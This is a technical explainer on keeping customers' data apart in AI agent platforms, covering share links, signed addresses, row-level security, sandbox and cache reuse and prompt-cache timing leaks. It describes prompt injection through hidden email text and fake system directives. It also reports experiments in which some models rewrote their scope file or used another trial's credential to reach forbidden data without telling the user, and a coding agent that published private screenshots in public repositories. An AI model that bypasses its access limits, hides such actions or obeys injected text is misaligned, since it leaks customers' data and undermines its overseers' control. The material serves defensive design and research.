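The content line needs the most thought. If the link opens the live run, the auditor will also see whatever Ana does next in the same conversation, which might be the payroll. A snapshot, a copy made when she shares the run, prevents this. It should include only what Ana can see and has chosen to send. She has read one answer and one spreadsheet, so she cannot sensibly consent to sharing 12 tool results she has never opened.

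| Choice | Protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A forgotten link stops working | The auditor may need it again later |
| Revocation | Ana can close a link sent to the wrong person | She has to notice the mistake, and copies survive |
| Sign-in | A stranger who finds the link cannot open it | The auditor needs an account or an emailed code |
| Search-engine exclusion | The page stays out of search results | Anyone who has the link can still open it |
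| Snapshot | Later work stays private | Later corrections do not reach the auditor |

For run records, a sensible default would be a snapshot that expires after a week or two, stays out of search engines and requires sign-in unless the user turns off that requirement. The server should send a "noindex" instruction with any page meant to stay out of search results, and the large search engines follow it. Many sites rely instead on a robots.txt file, which lists pages that search engines' crawlers should not open. A search engine may still list the address of such a page if another site links to it, and it won't find the "noindex" instruction because it doesn't open the page.

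In 2025, shared conversations from two chatbots turned up in search results. ChatGPT users could share a conversation by link and tick a box to make it discoverable. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* reports that the text beside the box mentioned web searches. Even so, Fast Company found nearly 4,500 shared conversations in Google's results, according to The Washington Times (2025), and many of the users evidently had not meant to publish them. CPO Magazine explains that anyone could search Google for the part of the address that all shared chats had in common and get long lists of them, without having to guess any links.

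The pages did not name the users, but several conversations contained details that would help to identify them (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI removed the option on 31 July 2025. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, took the episode as evidence that privacy settings are difficult to design, since many people misunderstood the result even after making two separate choices. Windows Central suggests that some people tick boxes without reading the text beside them.

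Three weeks later, more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, turned up in search engines. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, traced them to the "share" button, which people might use only to send a chat to one other person. The conversations included medical questions, business details and at least one password. The Grok total is about 80 times the ChatGPT total, but the two figures come from different searches and don't show which product's users were more likely to be exposed.

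The same problem now affects software that agents build. *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that Claroc had found more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build that anyone could open without signing in. Such an app may have a database behind it, so an open address can expose records that people add long after the app's creator has forgotten the link.

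### Files outside the application's checks

Platforms usually put files, such as the three from Ana's run, in object storage, a cloud service that keeps each file at its own web address. Browsers can download from it directly, which saves the platform from handling large files. But these downloads skip the code that checks who owns a run. The storage service applies its own access settings, and if those allow public access, the check on the run page doesn't protect the files.

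In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, had left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) lists 17.6 million files, mostly images, video and audio. They included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers, timestamps and costs, and more than 26,000 ZIP archives of conversation summaries and attached files. Some logs contained home addresses and dates of birth.

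The chat logs made up less than 1% of the files, but some came from another company's customer support chatbot, whose users had probably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews thought the exposure was most likely accidental and found no evidence of malicious access. The data went offline after Cybernews contacted 302.ai. Random file names would probably not have helped, because anyone who can list the contents of a storage area can read the names.

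Apps that let a phone or browser connect directly to a hosted database run a similar risk. The chatbot app Chat & Ask AI kept its data in Google's Firebase service, with settings that let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user and read it, 404 Media reported. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports that 300 million messages from more than 25 million users were exposed, based on the claims of the researcher who found the flaw. He then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Chat & Ask AI's developer fixed its own apps within hours of his report in January 2026.

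### Short-lived signed addresses

A platform can keep direct downloads and still check ownership. It makes the storage private, so the service refuses ordinary requests, and creates a temporary address for each download:

1. Ana's browser asks the platform for the bank statement.
2. The platform finds the run that produced the file and checks that Ana may see it.
3. The platform writes down the file's path, the permitted action (reading) and an expiry time five minutes away, and computes a signature from these and a secret key.
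4. Ana's browser receives an address containing the path, the expiry time and the signature.
5. The storage service recomputes the signature with the same key. If it matches and the time has not passed, the service sends the file.

In simplified form, the calculation in step 3 is:

```
signature = HMAC(secret_key, "read" + path + expiry)
```

HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can compute without the key. If Ben changes the path to reach another file or extends the expiry time, the signature no longer matches.

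Anyone who obtains the address within the five minutes can use it, so a signed address is a share link that expires quickly. The platform usually cannot cancel a single address, because the storage service keeps no list of them. The platform can change the signing key, but this also breaks every other address signed with that key.

Signed addresses lose most of their benefit if they last a long time or cover too many files. Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to training data using an Azure signed address, known as a SAS token. The link gave access to 38 terabytes, including passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages, according to Fortune (2023). The security company Wiz noticed the exposure in June 2023, and Microsoft revoked the token. An address that covered only the intended files would not have exposed the messages and keys.

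An agent platform should sign an address for one file at a time, with read-only access, when somebody requests the file. Run records should store the file's identifier, not the signed address. If an agent receives a signed address in a tool result, the platform will save it in the run record and the trace copy, and the address may still work when someone reads either one.

### When the agent chooses the address

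A well-protected store does not help if an agent puts the file somewhere else. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their work for colleagues to review. GitHub accepts such images through its website, but the agents worked from a command line, which had no equivalent. So some created a public repository and linked to the images there.

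Glow, a security company, reproduced this with Claude Code running the Opus 5 model. The agent worked out that GitHub fetches images anonymously, so an image in a private repository would appear broken to the reviewer, and it created a public repository instead. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether reviewers would see the images and whether the private repository would stay tidy, but not that strangers could see the images too.

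One manufacturer's screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the method as a saved skill within a week and published over a thousand images and recordings, some showing features months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under a personal username, so an audit of the company's own GitHub account would have missed them.

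Glow advises companies to start from a list of everyone who has contributed to their private code, including people who have left, and to check releases as well as ordinary files. Automated secret scanners help little because they read text, not pictures. The agents were trying to complete a reasonable request, so a ban on public uploads works best alongside a private way to do the same job. A platform can give its agents an upload tool that stores the image under the run's owner and returns a link that opens only for signed-in reviewers. A five-minute signed address would expire too soon, since the reviewer may not look until the next morning.

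## Enforcing the boundary between customers in the database and in the agent's tools

The `find_run` function shown earlier protects stored runs, but an agent's tools read much more. Suppose the platform also hosts its customers' accounts. It keeps Alder's and Birch's invoices, payments and supplier records in the same database tables, and a column in each table identifies the tenant. Every query a tool makes must then filter on that column. If a developer leaves the filter out, the query still works and returns every customer's rows.

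Developers will eventually leave out a filter, because each new tool adds more places to forget one. A platform with 40 tools that each read five tables has 200 filters to get right. If developers get each one right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is about 13%. A test database that holds only one customer's data won't reveal a missing filter, since it has no other customers' rows to return. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that the omission also produces no error in use.

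### Where to put the filter

A platform can move the filter from the individual tools into a shared module that makes all the queries, or into the database itself. It can also give each customer separate tables or a separate database, so that an ordinary query can't return another customer's rows.

| Where the boundary is | If a developer forgets the filter | Another mistake that breaks it | Main cost |
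|---|---|---|---|
| Each endpoint or tool | The query returns every tenant's rows | None needed | Somebody must review every query |
| One shared module | The program stops with an error | Code that opens its own connection can read every tenant | All existing queries must move to the module |
| Row-level security or restricted views | The database still applies the filter | Setting the wrong tenant exposes that tenant; an administrator's account exposes all | A rule or view for each table, and suitable indexes |
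| A schema per tenant | The query reads only the current tenant's tables | Selecting the wrong schema exposes one tenant; a shared account may reach all | Every change to a table happens once per tenant |
| A database per tenant | The query reads only that database | Connecting to the wrong database exposes one tenant; a management account may reach all | More connections, backups and upgrades |

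Baig and colleagues built a shared module for a Saudi company's hotel management software. A tool describes the data it needs, and the module writes the query. The module won't start without a list of the tenants whose data the caller may see, and it always limits the query to those tenants. If a developer tries to send hand-written SQL through it, the program crashes, which is much better than silently leaking data.

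The module's database account can still read every row, so a nightly export script that opens its own connection bypasses the filter. The researchers analysed the server's code and found that every tool that read the database went through the module, but a platform would have to repeat that analysis for every release. The module also relied on a hand-written list describing each table, and three entries were wrong until the team began checking the list against the real database on every test run.

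Row-level security puts the rule in the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a simple version looks like this:

```
alter table invoices enable row level security;
alter table invoices force row level security;

create policy own_tenant on invoices
    using (tenant = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

Before each request, the server sets `app.tenant` to the tenant from the verified login. If a tool then queries all invoices, PostgreSQL returns only that tenant's. The second line applies the rules to the table's owner, whom PostgreSQL otherwise exempts, because many applications log in as the owner. Administrators with superuser rights remain exempt.

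MySQL has no row-level security, so Baig and colleagues designed an equivalent from views, which are stored queries that can be read like tables. Each view includes the tenant filter, and the application's account can read the views but not the tables underneath, so a query that names a table directly fails with an error. They tested this on a local copy of the database. The live system still uses the shared module because changing the main database needed a separate approval.

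Both versions depend on a value that the server sets on the connection. SQL Server can lock that value until the connection closes, but in MySQL, and with the PostgreSQL setting above, any SQL on the connection can change it. This is a serious gap if an agent writes its own SQL, because an injected instruction could make it change the tenant before querying. Such an agent should connect through a database account that belongs to one tenant, with a rule based on the account's name.

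A schema is a named group of tables within a database. If Alder and Birch each have one, a query for invoices reads from whichever schema the connection has selected. Selecting the wrong schema exposes one other customer's data, while omitting a filter on shared tables exposes every customer's. But if one database account can open every schema, a query that names Birch's schema will succeed even when Alder's is selected. To prevent this, the platform needs a separate account for each customer. It also has to repeat every table change in each schema, so adding a column for 2,000 customers takes 2,000 changes, some of which may fail halfway.

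Separate databases make the boundary easier to inspect and let the platform restore or delete one customer's data without affecting anyone else's. They cost the most to run and make it harder to produce reports across all customers. Leaks could still come from the code that chooses a database for each request or from misuse of the credentials that manage all the databases. Baig and colleagues did not compare their design with separate schemas or databases, so the case for these two options is based on how databases work, not on measured leaks.

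For a platform with many small customers, it is reasonable to combine row-level security with a shared module, and to use separate databases for the few customers whose records would do the most damage if leaked. Giving each customer its own schema or database doesn't stop Ana's colleagues at Alder from seeing her payroll run, so the platform still needs to check that the user owns the run.

Microsoft's *MCP10*, a guide to over-sharing by agent tools, calls cross-tenant leakage "primarily an architecture responsibility" and treats automatic detection of personal data as a last resort. It recommends storing agents' context in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database under keys that begin with the tenant's identifier. But a query that omits the key can still search every tenant's data, so the platform also needs to control which queries its tools can make.

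### Tables that a query joins

A filter on one table does not limit the other tables in the same query. Suppose a hotel's agent lists this week's bookings with each guest's phone number. The tool filters the bookings by hotel, then looks up each guest in a customer table without a filter. This leaks data whenever a booking points to another hotel's customer record.

Such links were common in the system that Baig and colleagues audited, where about two fifths of the relationships between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst relationship, 15.72% of rows crossed, because hotels shared a registry of returning guests. Every crossing record the researchers inspected held a name and a telephone number. Another relationship from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a developer could not have judged the risk from a few examples. These figures show what an unfiltered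 join would have exposed, but the researchers did not run one on the live data.

Row-level security applies a table's rule to every query that uses the table, including joins, but it does not protect a table that has no rule. The shared module adds the filter to each joined table and records every table in the audit log. An earlier version recorded only the first table, so the log would not have shown that a query read customer records from a joined table.

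### When the model names the tenant

An ordinary program asks for the tenant that its code specifies. An agent's tool arguments are output from a model, and that output depends on everything the model has read, including text from strangers. Suppose Carla, a freelance bookkeeper, works for both Alder and Birch, and the invoice tool takes the tenant as an argument:

1. Carla asks her agent to summarise Alder's unpaid invoices.
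2. The agent reads an email from one of Alder's suppliers. Hidden text in it tells the agent to include Birch's invoices and send the supplier a copy.
3. The agent calls `get_invoices(tenant = "birch")`.
4. The server checks whether Carla may see Birch's invoices. She may, so it returns them.

The server has performed the right check correctly, and row-level security would also have accepted the call if the server had set the tenant from the argument. Baig and colleagues describe this as a variant of the confused deputy, a term the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 for a program tricked into using its privileges on someone else's behalf.

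The term "stochastic deputy" refers to three properties of an agent. It has more authority than the current request needs. Its choices can vary even when the input is the same, so nobody can prove that it will choose correctly. It also receives instructions and data through one channel, so an attacker's text competes with the user's. A system prompt that tells the agent to access only one customer's data goes through the same channel, so an attacker's text competes with it too. Testing can estimate how often the agent will fail but cannot show that it never will.

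If E(p) is the set of tenants that person p's credential covers, then one successful injection can reach:

```
reachable(p) = all rows of every tenant in E(p)
```

For Ana, that is only Alder, and for Carla, it is Alder and Birch. If the tools check the platform's own service account instead of the user's credential, a single email could put every customer on the platform at risk.

### Five rules for an agent's tools

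Baig and colleagues propose five properties, which they call invariants:

1. No tool has an argument that selects the tenant.
2. The server takes the list of permitted tenants only from a signed credential that it has verified.
3. A layer below the tools adds the tenant filter, so a tool cannot send a query without it.
4. The filter applies to every customer-owned table in the query, including joined ones.
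5. All results pass through one function that removes personal data the task does not need.

Under the first rule, the invoice tool becomes `get_invoices(status, limit)`. An injected instruction can still make the agent call it, but there is no tenant parameter for the agent to set to "birch". The next three rules ensure that the data still comes from the right tenant.

A program that reads the credential can easily break the second rule. During development, the team found that its parser accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic, and converted them to ordinary numbers. Several group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore have given access to the same tenant. The team also made its gateway delete any identity information that a caller supplied outside the credential.

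The fifth rule limits the damage from a permitted query. The company's server masks phone numbers and email addresses in every result, and no setting turns this off. It leaves guests' names visible because reception staff need them, so a result that reached the wrong hotel would still identify people.

Several products already support parts of this design. Google's *AuthServices* describes "authenticated parameters" for the company's database toolbox, which replace a tool argument with a value from the user's identity token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* gives an example in which the tenant identifier comes from the token. Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes how to pass the user's identity into the database session. Developers can then use it to trace requests and filter rows, though they have to write the filter themselves.

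### What happened in 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the first rule by giving agents a hotel task and changing only the tools. The simulated user could access three hotels but was working in one. In some trials, the user's message also asked for another hotel's figures and gave a plausible reason, such as preparing a comparison. The researchers counted a leak whenever the log showed that the server had returned another hotel's rows.

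| Tool design | Trials with the plausible request | Attempts to read the other hotel | Trials that returned its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, which the server checked | 41 | 26 | 26 |
| Hotel argument, plus an instruction to stay with one hotel | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | At least 24 | 12, all by changing the scope outside the tool |

The server granted every attempt when the argument was present. This is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem, because the user making the request was entitled to see the other hotel. A manager who wanted a comparison would have considered the answer correct.

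Hostile text produced more worrying results. Another 132 trials with the hotel argument included either a fake system directive in the user's message or an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. Agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 46 of these trials, and the server allowed it every time.

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro each obeyed the fake directive in all 18 trials, while Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 obeyed none of the hostile text. But Claude Opus 5 fetched the other hotel's data in all 18 trials in which it received the plausible request and the hotel argument. A platform could not have relied on the model's resistance to obvious attacks to protect against that request.

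The instruction to stay with one hotel seemed to work on Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of 18 with it. The other 15 trials of the instruction used GPT-5.6 models, which had declined the plausible request even without it, so those trials don't show that the instruction had any effect. The researchers did not try it on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the two models that had been easiest to mislead with hostile text.

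When the researchers removed the hotel argument, the agent could no longer make the request through a tool call. In 12 of the 56 trials, it got the data another way. The test system stored the agent's scope, the hotel it was permitted to access, in an ordinary file, and the agent used a command line to change that file or write a new one. Gemini did this in 11 of its 13 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in one of 13, and neither model told the user in any of these trials.

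The first two rules therefore depend on each other. If the scope is in a signed credential, an agent that changes the scope also invalidates the signature. The researchers sent altered, unsigned and expired credentials to the company's live server, which rejected them all. The researchers did not test whether it accepted a valid one.

A signature does not stop an agent from using somebody else's valid credential. Some agents in the experiment found and used the credential file from a neighbouring trial, and the log then recorded their actions under that trial. A platform should keep credentials outside the environment where the agent runs commands, and have a separate program add them to tool calls.

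Claude made no such change in any trial, and a controlled comparison found no leaks in 15 trials with a command line or 15 without. Access to the file made the bypass possible, but whether it happened depended on the model's behaviour. The models that had obeyed the hostile text never received it again without the hotel argument, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have looked for a way around the tool.

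### Narrowing each session to one customer

The five rules limit an agent to the tenants that its user's credential covers, which for Carla still includes both companies. In the hotel company's design, the filter uses the whole list of permitted tenants, so a call without a tenant argument can return rows from all of them. If Carla's platform worked this way, a request for unpaid invoices could put Birch's data into Alder's summary without any attack.

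Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their security goal is to keep an agent within the tenants its credential permits, not within the one tenant intended for a session. Their design also allows a separate tool that lets the agent select one of the permitted tenants, which is convenient but gives the choice back to the model. Their experiment used a narrower design, in which the version without a hotel argument served only the hotel the user was working in. The results therefore support limiting a session to one tenant more than they support the company's deployed system.

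Carla should make the choice herself, before the agent reads anything:

1. Carla selects Alder on the platform's own page and starts the task.
2. The server checks that she may work for Alder.
3. The server creates a signed credential that covers only Alder and expires when the run ends.
4. Every tool call in the run uses this credential, and the database filters on its single tenant.

Carla starts another run to work on Birch's accounts. The model should begin with an empty context, because if Alder's ledger were already in the conversation, the model could repeat it in Birch's report. If she needs to compare the two companies, she can approve a session that covers both. That session should have no tools that send data outside the platform and no access to emails from strangers.

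Snowflake's *External OAuth and configurable scopes for MCP servers (General availability)* (2026) describes a setting that restricts which database roles an agent's client can request. This can limit a session to one customer's data, but only if each role is limited to one customer. A platform that uses one broad "analyst" role for all its customers would gain little from it.

Narrowing does not limit what an attacker can do within the chosen tenant. The supplier's hidden text might still cause Carla's agent to send out Alder's ledger, but the agent could not reach Birch's.

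### What the filters cost

Filtering for one tenant is usually fast, because an index on the tenant column (a sorted list of its values) lets the database jump to the matching rows. Filtering for a list of tenants can be slower, because some ways of testing whether a row's tenant is on the list make the database examine every entry in the index.

Baig and colleagues timed searches of a large table using a list of three tenants. The slowest method took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. When they put the list in a small temporary table and joined it to the data, the same search took 101 milliseconds, about 57 times faster. The improvement depended on an index on the tenant column, and about a fifth of the tables had no such index.

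The deployed module's complete query took 452 milliseconds for three tenants, compared with 65 for a bare tenant filter, mostly because a second filter that removed deleted records had no suitable index. The query took about one second for 10 tenants but 10 seconds for 15, because the database switched to a slower search method. The query that the restricted views would use took about 1.5 seconds for 20 tenants, so these views would have been faster here as well as a stronger boundary, at least for users with many hotels. The researchers think a combined index would fix the module, but they could not test it on the read-only copy of the database.

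Opening new connections was also slow. Applications normally keep a pool of open connections and reuse them, but a reused connection may still be set to the previous user's tenant. To avoid this, the company opened a new connection for every request, which took about 638 milliseconds, or 21 times as long as a typical query. These connections were measured over a VPN to a private network, so a server near its database should connect much faster.

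The alternative is to keep the connection pool and set the tenant each time a request takes a connection. In PostgreSQL, a server can limit the setting to one transaction, so that it is cleared when the transaction ends. Mistakes can be serious, as reused connections have returned other people's data on live services. A platform that chooses a pool should test what happens when a request fails or times out halfway.

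All these measurements come from one company's database, and three of the four researchers work for that company. The speed figures depend on its tables and indexes and will not transfer directly to another platform. Other platforms will probably still need to check every joined table and index the tenant column.

### An identity stored inside the run

A valid credential at the time of a request may not protect the run later if the platform copies the user's identity into the run record. A background worker that starts the run later has no login to check, so it relies on that copy.

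LangSmith Agent Builder, LangChain's service for building agents without code, had a flaw in this step. The security researcher 0xn3va explains in *Executing AI agent on behalf another user in LangSmith Agent Builder (Resolved)* that the server wrote the user's identity into the run's settings but also stored settings it did not recognise. A later clean-up step could turn one of those extra settings into a replacement for the identity, and the worker would then run the agent as another user.

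Two other faults extended the harm beyond an incorrect name in the database. One component issued a new credential without properly verifying the old one, and a user could reassign an agent to another person's account. An attacker who knew a victim's user and tenant identifiers could combine the faults to use the services the victim had connected, such as Slack, Gmail or GitHub, without the victim having to click on anything. 0xn3va confirmed this by reading Slack messages through a test victim's account.

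The damage was greater because the connections belonged to the user's account rather than to individual agents. If Ana had connected her email for one agent and her calendar for another, someone impersonating her could have used both. A platform can reduce this risk by letting each agent use only the connections its owner has approved for it.

LangChain fixed the flaw on 6 February 2026, the day it received the report, and told the researcher that it had found no evidence of exploitation. LangChain's *Agent Server changelog* does not name the flaw, but several entries from the following two weeks appear to address the same weaknesses. On 7 February LangChain added validation for system settings in incoming requests. On 13 February it began checking that users own an agent before they start a run with it, unless the system provides that agent to everyone. On 19 February it changed how the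 server handles certain characters, so that two different setting names can't become the same.

A platform should store a run's owner in a separate database column that only the login code can write. The platform should also reject any setting it does not expect. When the worker starts the run, it should read the owner from that column, check that the person still has access, and request a new credential that works only for that tenant.

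## Separating the sandboxes and caches that runs share

A platform that checks ownership on every request and filters every query by tenant can still leak one customer's data to another through resources their runs share. Agents run code in sandboxes, servers keep connections open between requests, and caches store results to avoid recomputing them. Reusing these resources saves time, but the next user may receive data that the previous user left behind.

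### What a reused sandbox keeps

Starting a clean sandbox takes time, so a platform may keep a sandbox running after a job ends and give it to the next job. Engineers call such a sandbox "warm". If Ben's run gets the sandbox that Ana's run just used, several kinds of leftovers from her run can reach him.

| Left by Ana's run | How it affects Ben's run |
|---|---|
| The bank statement in the working folder | His agent lists the folder and opens the file |
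| A variable named `payments` in a Python session that is still running | His agent's code uses the same name and gets Alder's figures |
| A saved login for a tool | His agent's calls go out under Ana's name |
| A program running in the background | It reads or changes Ben's files as they arrive |

Ben would have the most trouble noticing the variable. If his agent's code didn't load Birch's payments, it would stop with an error in a clean sandbox. In the warm one, it would run normally and produce a report from Alder's payments.

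A clean-up script has to find every leftover, including kinds its author did not think of, so it is safer to destroy the sandbox and start a new one, as GitHub does for each agent session. A platform can avoid the wait by starting clean sandboxes in advance, as long as it gives each one to a single run or session and then destroys it.

A sandbox that lasts for a whole session lets Ana return to her spreadsheet but also gives malicious code more time to act. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes how a malicious prompt could start a background program in a ChatGPT sandbox. The program watched for new documents and replaced their links with phishing links, so one injected instruction could affect every file the user uploaded later in that session. The damage stayed within one user's session, but if the platform had reused the sandbox for other customers, the program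 could have altered their files too. A fresh sandbox for every run, where practical, limits such a program to a single task. A session sandbox should never serve two tenants, even if the same person, such as Carla, works for both.

### A service that separate sandboxes could all reach

Sandboxes can also exchange data through services they share. In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported that this had been possible between separate ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI had prevented the accounts' containers (the sandboxes in which ChatGPT runs code) from communicating directly with each other or freely reaching the internet, but they could all contact one internal service to get software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that one account's container could leave data on this service for another's to read.

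An attacker could take a victim's data through this channel only if the victim's own ChatGPT session sent it, so the victim first had to bring the attacker's instruction into a conversation. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), this could happen if the victim pasted in a malicious prompt, opened a shared conversation that contained one, or used a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that someone else had configured). When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and carried out the hidden task in the same turn.

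In Check Point's demonstration, the task was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account. Earlier conversations and files were also at risk, but Gulf News notes that someone who had connected no other services would have been less exposed. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible clue was a label beside the reply, which ChatGPT recorded after it had read the data.

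OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of use. Check Point demonstrated the attack but did not show that anyone had used it to steal ChatGPT users' email. But medianet also reports that, according to Check Point, the same internal service was behind a later compromise of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models.

A platform should therefore list every service that two customers' sandboxes can both reach, such as package stores, log collectors and file shares, and check whether one sandbox can write anything there that another can read. Sandboxes usually only need to download from a package store, so the platform can block all writes to it. If a service has to accept data, it needs a separate area for each customer.

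### How a cancelled request left its reply for someone else

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to the software that connected its servers to Redis, a fast temporary store for user information. The servers kept a pool of open connections to Redis and reused them. With Ana and Ben as the users, the fault worked like this:

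1. The server takes a connection from the pool and requests Ana's information.
2. Something cancels Ana's request before the server has read the reply.
3. The connection returns to the pool with Ana's reply still waiting in it.
4. The server takes the same connection for Ben and requests Ben's information.
5. The server reads the first waiting reply, which is Ana's, and uses it for Ben.

An ownership check before step 4 would have passed, because the server requested the right record. A pooled database connection that still has the previous user's tenant setting causes a different failure, in which the query itself runs for the wrong customer.

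Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data, and the user saw an error. Occasionally the type matched, and the server accepted the reply. The fault became serious at 1 a.m. that day, when OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused many more cancelled requests.

The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to others. The fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's details had reached someone else, because a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

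OpenAI corrected the library and added a check that data from the cache matches the user who asked for it. Other platforms can do the same by storing the owner inside each cached entry:

```
entry = cache.get("profile:" + caller.id)
if entry.owner != caller.id:
    close this connection
    record the mismatch
    read the profile from the database instead
```

The server should also close any connection whose request ended early, even though opening a new one takes longer. The owner check is still worth having, because it catches mix-ups whose cause nobody has foreseen.

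### Caches that return a stored answer

An exact-answer cache stores a reply and returns it when somebody sends the same question again. If the cache looks up answers by the question alone, Ana can ask "Which supplier invoices are overdue?" and Ben, using the same words a minute later, will receive Alder's list. The key (the value by which the cache finds an entry) should identify the customer as well:

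```
# Faulty
key = hash(model, question)

# Corrected
key = hash(tenant, user, model, question)
```

Every cache key should include the tenant, and also the user if the content is personal or permissions differ within the tenant. The same applies to cached tool results, such as a ledger extract. The server also has to check the user's current permissions before it reads the cache, or Ana could still get old payroll answers after losing access to payroll.

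Separate keys cause little repeated work here, because two companies rarely need the same answer about their own accounts. A platform can keep a shared cache for questions that companies have in common, such as "How do I export a spreadsheet?", provided that it stores only answers produced without any customer's data.

A semantic cache also returns a stored answer when a new question is similar, but not identical, to an earlier one. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the new list with those of earlier questions. If the similarity reaches a chosen threshold, it returns the earlier answer. The following example uses invented embeddings of three numbers, but real ones usually have hundreds or thousands.

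| Question | Embedding | Similarity to Ana's question |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: "Which supplier invoices are overdue?" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 |
| Ben: "Which suppliers have we not paid on time?" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Ben: "How do I add a new supplier?" | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

Each of these lists, treated as a vector, has length 1, so the similarity of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For Ben's first question, this is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. That is above the threshold of 0.90, so the cache returns Ana's answer to Ben.

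A threshold of 0.97 would prevent this leak, but no threshold can prevent every leak between the two customers, because Ben's request might use the same words as Ana's and score 1.00. The cache has to limit its search to the caller's own tenant before it compares any embeddings.

Attackers can also create false matches deliberately. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) presents an attack that does this between customers of a shared semantic cache and works across different embedding models. An attacker could use such a match to give another customer a misleading answer. Searching each tenant's cache entries separately prevents these attacks too, unless the attacker has an account in the victim's organisation.

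### What a prompt cache reveals

When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token, and the provider can save them in a prompt cache. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the model reuses the saved values and starts its answer sooner. A fast response can therefore reveal that somebody recently sent the same opening, even though the cache does not return anyone's text.

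For example, Ben may have a leaked copy of a contract and want to know whether anyone on the platform is working on it. If he can reproduce everything that comes before the contract in an agent's prompt, he can send that text followed by the contract and see whether it is already in the cache. He would learn that some customer had used the contract but not which one, though he might be able to guess if the group of customers is small.

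Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They first looked for caching within one account, then within one organisation, and finally between unrelated customers. The test between customers worked as follows:

1. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times, so that the provider would cache it.
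2. A second account sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers timed the first token of the reply.
3. They also timed replies to completely new random prompts.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the matching prompts were faster.

The researchers reported caching only when a difference as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of appearing without it. They found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, unrelated customers shared a cache for at least one model: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this was an embedding model. Its chat model shared a cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic.

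The researchers could distinguish cached from uncached prompts by timing fairly well, with an average precision of about 0.8 at most providers (1 is perfect, and chance would give about 0.5). Timing worked less well for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. Each test cost at most $8.44. A provider can have a cache even if tests find no timing difference. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its responses, but the researchers could not detect them by timing.

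At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues told them about the results. OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. The researchers also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but could not do so reliably, partly because each guess entered the cache and made later measurements ambiguous.

### What providers do now

OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* states that only members of the same organisation can share a cache, and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* also rules out sharing between organisations. Both providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache, so a customer who can see these figures can detect a cache hit without timing the response.

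Caching has become hard to give up because it saves so much money. Cached tokens cost 5% of the normal input price on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.5% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's newer models keep cache entries for at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours for a higher fee, while Anthropic's default is five minutes. A longer lifetime gives an attacker more time to test whether a particular text is in the cache.

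As with stored responses, the provider sees Alder and Birch as one customer if the platform uses its own key for both. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested five open-source gateways, programs that forward many customers' requests to model providers. None gave customers separate provider keys by default. The researchers used two customer accounts and sent four requests through each gateway. With Ana and Ben as the customers, the results for OpenAI's models were:

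| Request | Tokens from the cache |
|---|---|
| Ana sends a long text | 0 |
| Ben sends the same text | 1,408 |
| Ana sends it again | 1,408 |
| Ben sends an unrelated text | 0 |

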